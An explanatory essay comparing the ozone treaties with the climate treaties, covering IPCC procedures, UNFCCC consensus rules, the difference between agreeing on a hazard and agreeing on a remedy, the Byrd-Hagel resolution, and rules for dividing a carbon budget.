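# Agreement on the Danger Without Agreement on the Remedy: Climate Treaties Compared with Ozone and AI

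## The treaties and scientific panels being compared

Governments have tried to manage ozone depletion and climate change by treaty since the 1980s. Ozone depletion is the thinning of a layer of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the sun. Climate change, as the treaties use the term, is the warming of the planet by carbon dioxide and other gases that human activity releases. The scientific findings on climate change have grown firmer for more than thirty years, and governments have repeatedly accepted them but have committed to far less than the findings imply.

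The order was almost the reverse for ozone. Governments signed a treaty with binding cuts in September 1987, while the science was still what Benedick, the chief US negotiator, called "speculative". Computer models gave contradictory predictions each time researchers refined them, and instruments had not yet detected the predicted thinning over the middle latitudes. Proof that industrial chemicals were causing the Antarctic ozone hole came only in March 1988. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, asks why ozone depletion, a latecomer in science and politics, received a swift response when climate change, studied since the nineteenth century, did not.

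In 1987, ozone science was unsettled about whether and how fast the damage was happening, but fairly clear about what it would mean. Benedick, speaking in 2001, thought the negotiators had clearly understood that a thinning ozone layer would have global and deadly effects within decades. On climate, Benedick considered the basic theory equally robust but the timing, location and severity of the harm much less certain.

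### Why both problems cross borders

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, insulation, electronics and spray cans. They do not burn, poison people or corrode metal, and they were cheap to make. Their stability also makes them harmful, because they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so it can destroy many ozone molecules without being used up. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this hypothesis in 1974. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and damages animals and plants.

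Greenhouse gases let sunlight through but absorb part of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, so the surface warms. Carbon dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, matters most in the long run, and methane and several other gases add to the effect. Unlike CFCs, which exist only because factories make them, carbon dioxide also circulates naturally between air, oceans and living things. Grundmann points out that people can shrink their contribution to that cycle but cannot remove it.

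Both kinds of gas spread around the globe from wherever they are released, and both stay in the air for decades or longer, so each year's emissions add to those of earlier years. A country cannot protect the atmosphere above it by cutting only its own emissions, and it bears the full cost of a cut that benefits everyone.

States have an incentive to free ride, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. No authority can compel them to take part, so a treaty has to make joining more attractive than staying out. It can offer side payments, which are money or technology that a country receives in return for joining or complying, or it can make staying out more expensive. The ozone negotiators did both.

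### The agreements in order of date

| Year | Agreement or body | Whom it binds | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | All parties | Cooperate in ozone research, share information and take "appropriate measures". No limits on CFCs. |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | All parties, with a ten-year delay for developing countries that use little | Freeze and then halve consumption of the main CFCs, measured against 1986. |
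| 1988 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Nobody | None. The panel assesses research for governments. |
| 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) | All parties, developed countries more heavily | Report emissions and work towards keeping greenhouse gases at a safe level. No binding emission targets. |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Developed countries | Cut emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels during 2008–2012. |
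| 2015 | Paris Agreement | All parties | Submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a pledge that each country sets for itself. No legal duty to achieve it. |

The Vienna Convention was a framework treaty, meaning one that sets up cooperation and leaves firm limits to later protocols. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), commits parties to control activities "should it be found" that they harm or are likely to harm the ozone layer. Governments thus agreed in 1985 to investigate a possible danger and postponed deciding who would have to cut what.

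Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set numerical limits. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each party to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production, with small allowances for supplying developing countries. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head could delay each step by ten years.

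The protocol dealt with free riding through trade restrictions. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from any country that had not joined. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their own consumption. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and, in time, suppliers. It could escape the import bans only by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits anyway. The protocol also provided for side payments. Parties undertook to facilitate subsidies, aid and credits so that developing countries could adopt alternative technology, and they later set up a dedicated fund, which Benedick describes as the first global environmental fund.

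The 1987 cuts were modest compared with later ones. From 1990, parties had to review them at least every four years, with advice from expert panels, and could tighten them without negotiating a new treaty. They did so quickly once the evidence on the Antarctic ozone hole was available. By Benedick's count, the list of controlled substances grew from 8 to more than 90.

The climate treaties also began with a framework. The UNFCCC set the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not define that level. Kyoto added binding targets for developed countries only. Governments failed to agree on new terms at Copenhagen in 2009. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, parties instead share a goal of limiting warming to between 1.5 and 2°C, and each decides its own contribution. Grundmann calls this method "pledge and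 review" because governments make voluntary pledges and are expected to strengthen them over time.

Parties can also leave. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026 (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered withdrawal from the UNFCCC and the IPCC (World Resources Institute, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026). No other country has announced that it wants to leave the UNFCCC, which every nation had signed (Carbon Brief, *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*). Withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect a year after written notice, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) puts the American exit in 2027.

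### How the IPCC works

Benedick helped bring about the IPCC. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for the last round of ozone talks, he urged the US government to propose a formal international body to assess climate science, modeled on the ozone assessments. Earlier climate reports had come from a small and largely self-selected group of scientists, and Benedick thought a larger group working under an intergovernmental body would be more credible. Opponents of environmental regulation inside the Reagan administration liked the idea because they hoped it would give governments more control over the science, and some environmentalists disliked it for the same reason.

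The IPCC is a UN body whose members are governments, but scientists write its reports. It does no research of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how societies can adapt, and mitigation (ways of reducing emissions). The sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, had more than 700 selected authors and came to about 8,000 pages, according to *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026). The seventh is due to finish in 2029 or 2030.

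The panel's procedures, IPCC (2013), lay down how a report comes about:

1. Governments agree on the report's scope and outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected leadership of each working group picks the author teams from those lists and from other known specialists. Each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.
3. The authors assess the published literature. They have to identify competing views that have significant scientific support, and to express uncertainty in standardised language.
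4. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments together review the second.
5. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line in a plenary session.

Governments approve only the summaries line by line. They "accept" the long chapters underneath without debating the wording, so diplomats have little control over the scientists' full account. But few politicians read the chapters. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of this last stage, describes the summaries as the panel's most widely circulated product and a source of sentences for ministers' speeches and press coverage.

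Governments therefore bargain hard during approval. Delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary that closed the sixth assessment, and EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, among them the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened it. The bargaining is still useful, because a government that has approved a sentence word by word cannot easily dispute it later. Buck and colleagues find that negotiators under the UNFCCC do not usually question the agreed findings. An exception came in 2018, when a few governments, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, refused to let a climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming.

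The procedures also require the summaries to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". Authors can describe the effects of a given level of warming, or what a given measure would cost and achieve, but they do not recommend which measure to adopt or which country should pay for it. Governments settle those matters, if at all, in the treaty negotiations.

### Deciding by consensus

Countries negotiate mainly at the yearly conference of the parties to the UNFCCC, or COP. The COP decides by consensus, which in UN practice generally means that no party states an objection, so a handful of countries can block a text that all the others want.

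Most environmental treaties let parties vote when they cannot reach consensus. The Vienna Convention lets parties adopt an amendment by a three-fourths majority once they have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting a two-thirds majority that also represents at least half of total consumption tighten the cuts in chemicals already on the list. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it.

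Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, recounts that rule 42 of the draft climate rules similarly provided for a last-resort vote by two-thirds. Before the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, members of the oil exporters' group OPEC, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions, and lobbyists with ties to fossil fuel and car companies advised them. Donor countries also refused to let developing countries outvote them on money. The parties never adopted the rules. They apply the draft at every session "with the exception of rule 42", in the words of the secretariat's guide for presiding officers (UNFCCC, 2017), and consensus applies by default.

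Nobody has defined how many objections break a consensus. Six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia, the only country objecting, on the ground that consensus does not require unanimity.

The latest conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, shows how the rule works when two blocs disagree. It closed on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement, for the first time since 2009, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). A group led by Saudi Arabia, with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties refused a text without one. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the final draft. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at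 COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. The parties still adopted several narrower decisions, and they postponed the agenda item on how to take decisions until the next session.

The effect of a voting rule is hard to predict. Depledge argues that the need for consensus has slowed and weakened many decisions, but notes that it did not prevent the adoption of Kyoto or Paris. A majority could adopt a stronger climate treaty over the objections of a few large emitters, but those emitters could then decline to ratify it.

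### Hazard consensus and remedy consensus

Depledge writes that as early as the first COP, in Berlin, delegates broadly agreed that the commitments in the UNFCCC were inadequate but had no consensus on what to do about it.

"Hazard consensus" here means agreement that a danger exists, on what causes it and on roughly how serious it is. The term means little unless we specify who agrees, since scientists, governments and the public can hold quite different views. "Remedy consensus" means agreement on what to do, how much of it, who must do it, who pays and how to enforce it. The hazard gap is how far current opinion is from hazard consensus, and the remedy gap is how far it is from remedy consensus. These terms can describe any danger that crosses borders, including advanced AI.

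Scholars have drawn much the same distinction in different terms. Grundmann uses two that Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. A "tame" problem has an identifiable solution and a clear test of success, while a "wicked" problem has neither, so people keep arguing about what would count as solving it. Grundmann classes ozone as tame and climate as wicked, and criticises the "linear model", the belief that policy follows naturally once the science is agreed. His terms classify problems by their structure, whereas hazard and remedy consensus classify agreements by their content, so we can use them to assess how far each kind of agreement has progressed on a single problem.

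## What it means to agree that a danger exists

Two people who both call climate change dangerous may not agree on very much. They could still differ on:

- whether the change is happening;
- what is causing it;
- how large it will be and how much harm it will do;
- whether the harm suddenly gets worse beyond some threshold, and where that threshold lies.

Hazard consensus is agreement on the first two points and rough agreement on the third. It does not require unanimity. It also does not require visible damage, because people can agree that a process will cause harm before anyone can measure the harm. They can also agree without knowing where a threshold lies, although this uncertainty makes it harder to judge how serious the danger is.

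Researchers show what they think in papers and assessments, governments in the texts they approve, and the public in answers to pollsters. In Gallup polls cited in Grundmann's *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002), the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming was 35% in 1991, 24% in 1997, 40% in 2000 and 33% in 2001. The share showed no clear trend in a decade when scientists were becoming more confident. The polls measured worry rather than belief, and some respondents may have accepted the science but worried more about something else. A contributor to the magazine Asterisk describes a similar pattern in later surveys, in which most people endorse mainstream climate science but are not willing to pay much for climate policy.

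Governments can also change their minds. In 2021, the United States and other governments approved the IPCC's firmest statement on human influence. Less than five years later, President Trump ordered the country out of the panel.

### Human influence in six IPCC reports

The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1990. The table gives each assessment's conclusion on human influence and its estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods* sets the conclusions side by side, and McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, compares the wording and charts the sensitivity estimates.

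| Report | Conclusion on human influence | Probability | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural. | None given | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." | None given | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the last 50 years. | At least 66% | 1.5–4.5°C |
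| 2007 | Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. | At least 90% | 2–4.5°C |
| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause of that warming. | At least 95% | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. | Stated as fact | 2.5–4°C |

The percentages come from a fixed scale that IPCC authors use to express how probable they think a finding is. They do not show what share of scientists agree with it.

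The IPCC's *First Assessment Report* (1990) noted that the observed warming was about as large as the models predicted, but also about as large as natural swings in climate. Natural variability could therefore account for most of the warming, or could be hiding an even larger human effect. The report described unequivocal detection of the human effect as unlikely for a decade or more. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) lists that forecast among the points on which the science had since advanced.

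Several kinds of evidence accounted for the change. By 2001 researchers had a longer and better-checked temperature record, new estimates of natural variability, and reconstructions of the past thousand years in which recent warming looked unusual. They could also check whether the pattern of temperature change matched its suspected cause. Greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, and instruments have recorded both. A brighter sun would have warmed both layers.

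The claim also changed between reports. The 1995 report said only that some human influence was detectable. The reports from 2001 to 2013 attributed most of the recent warming to humans or greenhouse gases, with rising confidence. The 2021 headline drops "most" and states as certain that humans have warmed the planet. The report gives the amount separately, with a best estimate that humans had caused 1.07°C of warming by the 2010s, about all of the warming that had occurred. We should therefore be careful about reading the table as a single probability that rises from report to report.

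These conclusions are also evidence of what governments accept, because delegates approve the summaries line by line. McSweeney recounts that Luxembourg proposed the word "unequivocal", with support from the Netherlands, France, the UK, Jamaica and others. Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it, and Saudi Arabia then accepted a compromise with a small editorial change. Delegates approved the whole summary on 6 August 2021, according to IISD's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). Since the countries that objected had economic reasons to prefer weaker wording, their acceptance is stronger evidence of agreement than that of countries that supported the sentence from the start.

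### Counting papers

Researchers have also tried to measure agreement by counting published papers. The best-known count is *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues. It covered 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched a search for "global warming" or "global climate change". Two volunteers independently rated each abstract, without seeing who had written it, on a seven-point scale from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection.

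About 66% of the abstracts took no position on human-caused warming, 33% endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% expressed uncertainty. The famous 97% is the share that endorsed it among the abstracts that took a position.

Critics objected that the 97% figure leaves out two-thirds of the sample. Cook's team had also asked the papers' authors to rate them, and they classed only about 35% as taking no position. Many abstracts were probably silent because their authors saw no need to restate something familiar. Among the papers that took a position by their authors' ratings, 97% again endorsed a human cause. The economist Richard Tol criticised the sampling and found inconsistencies between the raters, but did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause. Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 with 3,000 papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical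 ones.

Other critics accept the numbers but question their use. Grundmann (2018) points out that the consensus covers only minimal statements, such as that human activity is the most likely cause of observed warming. He cites *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017), in which he, Warren Pearce and other colleagues argued that repeated efforts to prove this point distract from harder disagreements about values and policy. The counts establish that researchers agree on the cause, but they contain almost no information on how bad the effects will be.

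### What stayed uncertain

Estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide, barely changed for decades. A US study group arrived at a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned to the original range in 2013. Warming at the bottom of that range would be a manageable problem for many countries, while warming at the top could be a catastrophe. Grundmann considered the lack of agreement on sensitivity very important because people need the number to weigh the costs and benefits of acting.

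The 2021 assessment made this objection partly out of date by narrowing the likely range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The mildest outcomes now look improbable, though "likely" still leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside the range.

Future emissions add an uncertainty that climate research cannot remove. The IPCC projects that the last two decades of this century will be 1.0 to 1.8°C warmer than the late 19th century if emissions are very low, and 3.3 to 5.7°C warmer if they are very high. The size of the danger therefore depends partly on the remedy adopted. A contributor to Asterisk complains that researchers have often treated a very high emissions scenario as the normal course of events, although it assumes that coal use per person will increase sixfold by 2100.

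People also disagree about how much of the harm has already occurred. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* says human-induced climate change is already affecting many weather and climate extremes in every region. The Asterisk essay accepts this for heat and heavy rain but argues that nobody has yet detected a worldwide increase in hurricanes, droughts or floods.

The least settled question is when warming becomes "dangerous", a word that governments left undefined in the UNFCCC. Before the industrial era, the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Grundmann notes that ambitious plans would hold the level between 400 and 500, that some campaigners want to bring it below 350, and that there is no agreed safe level. The 2°C goal began as a thought experiment by the economist William Nordhaus in the 1970s. Governments chose it, and later 1.5°C, as targets,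 but according to the essay in Asterisk, neither figure is a physical boundary like the boiling point of water.

The climate may still have thresholds even though the targets do not mark them, and further research has made scientists less sure about two of the risks, the collapse of a system of Atlantic currents and the break-up of ice sheets. The currents carry warm water from the tropics towards Europe. In 2013, the IPCC put the chance of their collapse this century at no more than 10%. In 2021 it declined to give a number and said only that it had medium confidence that they would not collapse abruptly before 2100. It also could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets break up.

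Even perfect knowledge of the physics would not settle what counts as dangerous. A low-lying island state may regard 1.5°C of warming as a disaster, while a cold, rich country may see it as an inconvenience. Governments therefore agree strongly on whether the climate is changing and why, reasonably well on how much warming is likely, and only weakly on how much is too much.

### What scientists knew about ozone in September 1987

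Governments signed the Montreal Protocol with less evidence. Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, describes a series of changes in what ozone scientists agreed on. The chapter begins in 1978, when they agreed only that CFCs were a potentially serious but unconfirmed danger.

Nine years later, that was still nearly true. Benedick (2005) recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Nobody had found an increase in ultraviolet radiation at the ground, and the few measurements available showed a decrease.

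The Antarctic ozone hole was alarming, but it did not fit the theory. British scientists reported in 1985 that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% below its 1960s level. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had passed over the same region, but programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below the models' predictions. Most scientists in 1987 regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

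Firmer evidence arrived soon after the signing. An expedition had been measuring the air over Antarctica during the negotiations, and about two weeks after they ended, it announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reviewed all the earlier measurements, reported a small but significant loss of ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986.

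Benedick writes that the panel's findings implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann reads its report as showing a consensus that ozone was declining worldwide, but not on why. Both accounts place the stronger evidence after the 1987 treaty, so their disagreement has little bearing on what was known when the treaty was agreed.

The later research also revealed a threshold that nobody had suspected. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without visibly affecting ozone, but above that level the springtime ozone collapsed.

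The negotiators had what amounts to a conditional hazard consensus, namely that serious damage would eventually follow if emissions kept growing. They had not agreed that global ozone loss had begun, that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole, or that there was a threshold. About 150 scientists from several countries had worked together for more than a year on an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, published in 1986. The models differed on the amount, place and timing of the loss, but all predicted that adding chlorine would reduce ozone high in the stratosphere. Negotiators also broadly understood how harmful a thinner ozone layer would be.

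### Grundmann's argument

Grundmann has used this history to attack a common belief about science and policy. The argument has six steps:

1. The founders of the IPCC believed that scientific disagreement holds up regulation, and that a single agreed assessment would clear the way for it.
2. Governments nevertheless restricted CFCs while the science was uncertain.
3. Scientific consensus is therefore not necessary for ambitious policy.
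4. The IPCC did build a broad consensus on climate change, and governments still agreed on much more modest measures.
5. Scientific consensus is therefore not sufficient either.
6. Something else must explain why the ozone talks succeeded. Grundmann's answer is public expectation, which outspoken scientists and the news media helped to create, together with pressure from leading countries.

Most of the evidence for the first step comes from Robert Watson, who led the international ozone assessments. In the early 1980s, six bodies published reports on ozone, and Watson told Grundmann that industry concentrated on the differences between them. Watson therefore persuaded scientists to write one report together. The IPCC later followed the same model.

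For the second step, Grundmann points to American restrictions on CFCs in the 1970s, which rested on disputed model calculations, and to the ozone hole, which was still unexplained in 1987. The main evidence on climate is the conference at The Hague in November 2000. The EU and the United States agreed there that humans were changing the climate and that governments had to respond, but the talks broke down over how far countries could use emissions trading and forests to meet their Kyoto targets. Grundmann (2006) repeats in *Ozone and climate* that governments adopted ambitious rules on ozone under uncertainty, but modest rules on climate despite a large consensus.

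The last step is the weakest. Grundmann found eight articles on the ozone talks in the *New York Times* in the weeks before the Montreal Protocol, but only two reports in the German press. The US government was pushing for strong controls at the time, and the European Community was resisting them. On climate, European governments pushed for strong controls and the US resisted, and the European papers covered the issue more. Around four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* carried 158 reports on the greenhouse effect, the *Financial Times* 118 and the *New York Times* 83.

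However, two of those conferences took place in Germany, and without them the totals differ little (72, 79 and 71). It is also unclear which way the influence ran. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat who chaired the ozone negotiations, recalled that the American delegation deliberately used the media to put pressure on reluctant governments. If so, the coverage was partly a result of American policy.

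Grundmann suggests that the IPCC's pursuit of consensus was counterproductive. Ozone scientists such as Sherwood Rowland had openly demanded a ban on CFCs, and gained credibility when the ozone hole appeared. Climate scientists stayed within the official consensus and left the debate in the newspapers to the sceptics. In 1999, after a draft report leaked, the heads of one IPCC working group advised its authors to answer journalists with "no comment". Grundmann rightly calls this lesson speculative, because we cannot observe how the climate debate would have gone without the IPCC.

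### The case for joint assessments

Benedick calls international scientific consensus "essential" but also describes how speculative the science was. These statements are consistent if "consensus" refers to the body of data and analysis that governments shared, since they did not share proof of damage. Benedick considers this common body of evidence the prerequisite for a deal between countries whose positions had seemed irreconcilable. Without it, each delegation could have brought its own national report and argued about whose was right.

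Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives experts an even larger role. The article predates Grundmann's work, so it is a rival account rather than a reply. Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy goals. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the rules. Haas argues that they affected both the timing and the strictness of the controls, chiefly by influencing the US government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. He relied on documents and more than 35 interviews, most of them presumably with people who had reason to think that expertise had mattered.

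Grundmann replies that no such community existed before the joint assessments. A few scientists spoke out, and many of their colleagues considered Rowland an extremist.

The two sides also explain the behaviour of American industry differently. In September 1986, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted the need for international controls. Benedick writes that they recognised the growing scientific consensus. Grundmann thinks they wanted their European competitors to face the restrictions American companies already faced at home. The dates fit either explanation. But European producers could read the same joint assessment and still cited scientific uncertainty to oppose controls, so the assessment alone cannot explain why the American companies changed position. Commercial interest evidently affected how much doubt a company or government found in the same evidence.

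Benedick and Grundmann also disagree about whether scientists and campaigners should have been more outspoken. Benedick instructed the American delegation never to exaggerate the science, and recalls that environmental groups in the 1980s mostly avoided apocalyptic language about ozone. On climate, Benedick blames some of these groups for overstating the case after the hot summer of 1988. This provoked a reaction from industry, and the public lost interest when the predicted disasters did not arrive soon. Grundmann, by contrast, thinks there was too little advocacy. Neither offers evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations.

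### How much two cases can prove

One ambitious treaty adopted without scientific consensus is enough to refute the claim that governments never adopt ambitious rules without it. Grundmann's negative conclusions therefore do not need a large sample, but they do depend on exactly what was missing from the scientific consensus in 1987.

Governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs before scientists agreed that damage to the ozone layer had begun or on what was causing the ozone hole. This shows that governments can act without agreement on those points. It does not show that they would have acted if scientists had also disagreed about whether chlorine destroys ozone, or whether a thinner ozone layer would matter. Whether the case is an example of ambitious action without consensus also depends on whether halving CFC use counts as ambitious. Governments agreed to eliminate CFCs only after the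 findings of 1988, so consensus may have been important for that step even if it was unnecessary for the first.

Two cases cannot settle whether joint assessments helped, or by how much. Benedick and Haas could be right in the weaker sense that joint assessments make agreement more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. To test this, we would need comparable problems that governments tackled without a joint assessment. Ozone and climate also differ in the number of producers, the cost of change and the number of countries involved, and any of these differences could explain the outcome. The two cases are not independent either, because the founders of the IPCC were copying the ozone assessments.

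The conclusion that consensus is not sufficient is better supported, because the science grew much stronger over the period of the climate treaties. Governments adopted Kyoto's binding targets in 1997, when the IPCC had said only that the "balance of evidence" suggested a human influence on climate. By the time of the Paris Agreement in 2015, they had accepted that humans were at least 95% likely to be the main cause of recent warming, so doubt about the cause cannot explain why they settled for voluntary pledges.

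## What it means to agree on a remedy

What the governments in Paris lacked was remedy consensus, which has five parts:

1. The target: how far to reduce the harm, and by when.
2. The measures: which laws, taxes or technologies will bring the reduction about.
3. Who acts: how much of the reduction each country has to make.
4. Who pays: whether each country bears the cost of its own cuts or gets help from others.
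5. Compliance: how the parties find out whether a country has kept its promise, and what they do if it has not.

Who acts and who pays are separate matters because a poor country can cut its emissions with a rich country's money.

| Part | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Halve consumption of the main CFCs by 1998 | Limit warming to between 1.5 and 2°C |
| Measures | Limits on production and consumption | Each country chooses its own |
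| Who acts | All parties on one schedule, with a ten-year delay for developing countries that use little | All parties, but each decides how much |
| Who pays | Each party, with a general promise of aid to developing countries | Developed countries owe developing ones financial help, but the parties still argue about the amount |
| Compliance | Trade restrictions against countries that stay out | Reports and reviews, with no penalty |

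Parties can agree on some parts of a remedy and not on others. In Paris they agreed on a target but not on how much each country had to do to reach it. Such partial agreement is easy to overestimate, because a government can support a common target for years without knowing what its own share would be.

Experts can also agree on a measure that governments reject. Economists have long favoured a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, imposed through a tax or through permits that companies buy and sell. Companies then cut emissions wherever that is cheaper than paying the charge. In 2019, more than 3,500 American economists signed a statement recommending a carbon tax as the most cost-effective way to reduce emissions, but Congress has never adopted one. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it, and Canada dropped its charge on consumers'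 fuel in 2025. The European Union, however, has priced emissions from power stations and factories since 2005. The economists' case rests mainly on the total cost of cutting emissions, but voters also care who bears that cost, and a carbon price makes it visible whenever they buy fuel.

Even economists who agreed on a carbon price did not all agree on how high it should be. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology and a critic of the mainstream view, writes that most climate economists recommended starting with a low price and raising it gradually, because they considered immediate decarbonisation too expensive.

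### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The UNFCCC's principle for deciding who acts is "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries share responsibility for protecting the climate, but some have to do more than others. The two usual reasons for treating them differently are that some have contributed more to the problem and some can better afford to deal with it. These reasons often apply to the same countries, but a country that became rich recently may be able to pay a lot and have a short history of emissions.

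Governments avoided choosing between the two reasons by drawing up a list of countries. Annex I of the UNFCCC listed the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, along with the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The other 129 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, counted as developing. At the Berlin conference in 1995, the parties decided that the next agreement would strengthen the commitments of Annex I countries and place no new ones on developing countries. Negotiators were to finish it in Kyoto in December 1997.

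The US Senate objected before they did. The text of the resolution, in the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), sets out two kinds of agreement that the United States should not sign:

- one that required Annex I countries to limit emissions, unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same period;
- one that would seriously harm the American economy.

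The U.S. Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, named after its two main sponsors, by 95 votes to none on 25 July 1997, with five senators not voting (*Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution was not legally binding, but it was a credible warning because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Susan Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that it also covered any later agreement under the UNFCCC.

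In a March 2001 letter quoted in Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, President George W. Bush cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as evidence of a "clear consensus" that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective. But the senators voted more than four months before governments adopted the protocol, so they were setting conditions for a future treaty.

The resolution did not dispute that climate change was dangerous. The senators complained that exempting developing countries was inconsistent with "the need for global action on climate change". They noted that developing countries' emissions were rising quickly and might overtake those of the United States and other OECD countries as early as 2015. Some of the 95 may have doubted the science and found unfairness a more convenient objection. But the vote shows that senators with different views on climate change could all object to the same division of the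 work.

They had less information when they objected to the cost. On the day of the vote, one senator placed in the Congressional Record (1997) a newspaper article criticizing the Clinton administration for declining to publish a formal estimate after promising an economic model of the treaty for more than a year.

The case for the exemption was also reasonable. Sunstein notes that wealthy countries had been the main contributors to both ozone depletion and climate change, so they should arguably pay poorer countries to reduce the risk. The senators were looking at where emissions were growing, while developing countries were looking at where past emissions had come from, so both could be right about the facts and still disagree about who should act.

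### Dividing a carbon budget

Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide people emit over time. Any temperature target therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without missing the target. If one country uses more of the budget, the others have to use less.

Suppose the world has emitted 100 units so far and can emit 100 more. Country A has 20% of the world's people, produces 50% of current emissions and emitted 75 of the first 100 units. Country B accounts for the rest. The table shows how three common rules would divide the remaining budget.

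| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to current emissions | 50 | 50 |
| In proportion to population | 20 | 80 |
| Equal emissions per person, counting the past | −35 | 135 |

The last rule counts past and future emissions together, for a total of 200 units. A has 20% of the people, so it is entitled to 40 units, but it has already used 75 and therefore owes 35. It would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air or pay B to leave part of B's share unused.

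The difference between the first and last rules is 85 units, almost the whole budget, although A and B agree on every fact about the climate. They could also agree to count past emissions but disagree about how much weight to give them. If each past unit counted half as much as a future one, A would owe only 7.5 units.

In 2020, Nicole van den Berg and colleagues applied five such rules to real countries, including division by current emissions, gradual convergence to equal emissions per person, and ability to pay. When they took historical emissions into account, developed countries could end up with large negative budgets. Every rule but one also gave developed countries less than they would emit if the world made its cuts wherever they were cheapest. The exception was division by current emissions, which economists call grandfathering because it lets existing emitters keep their advantage.

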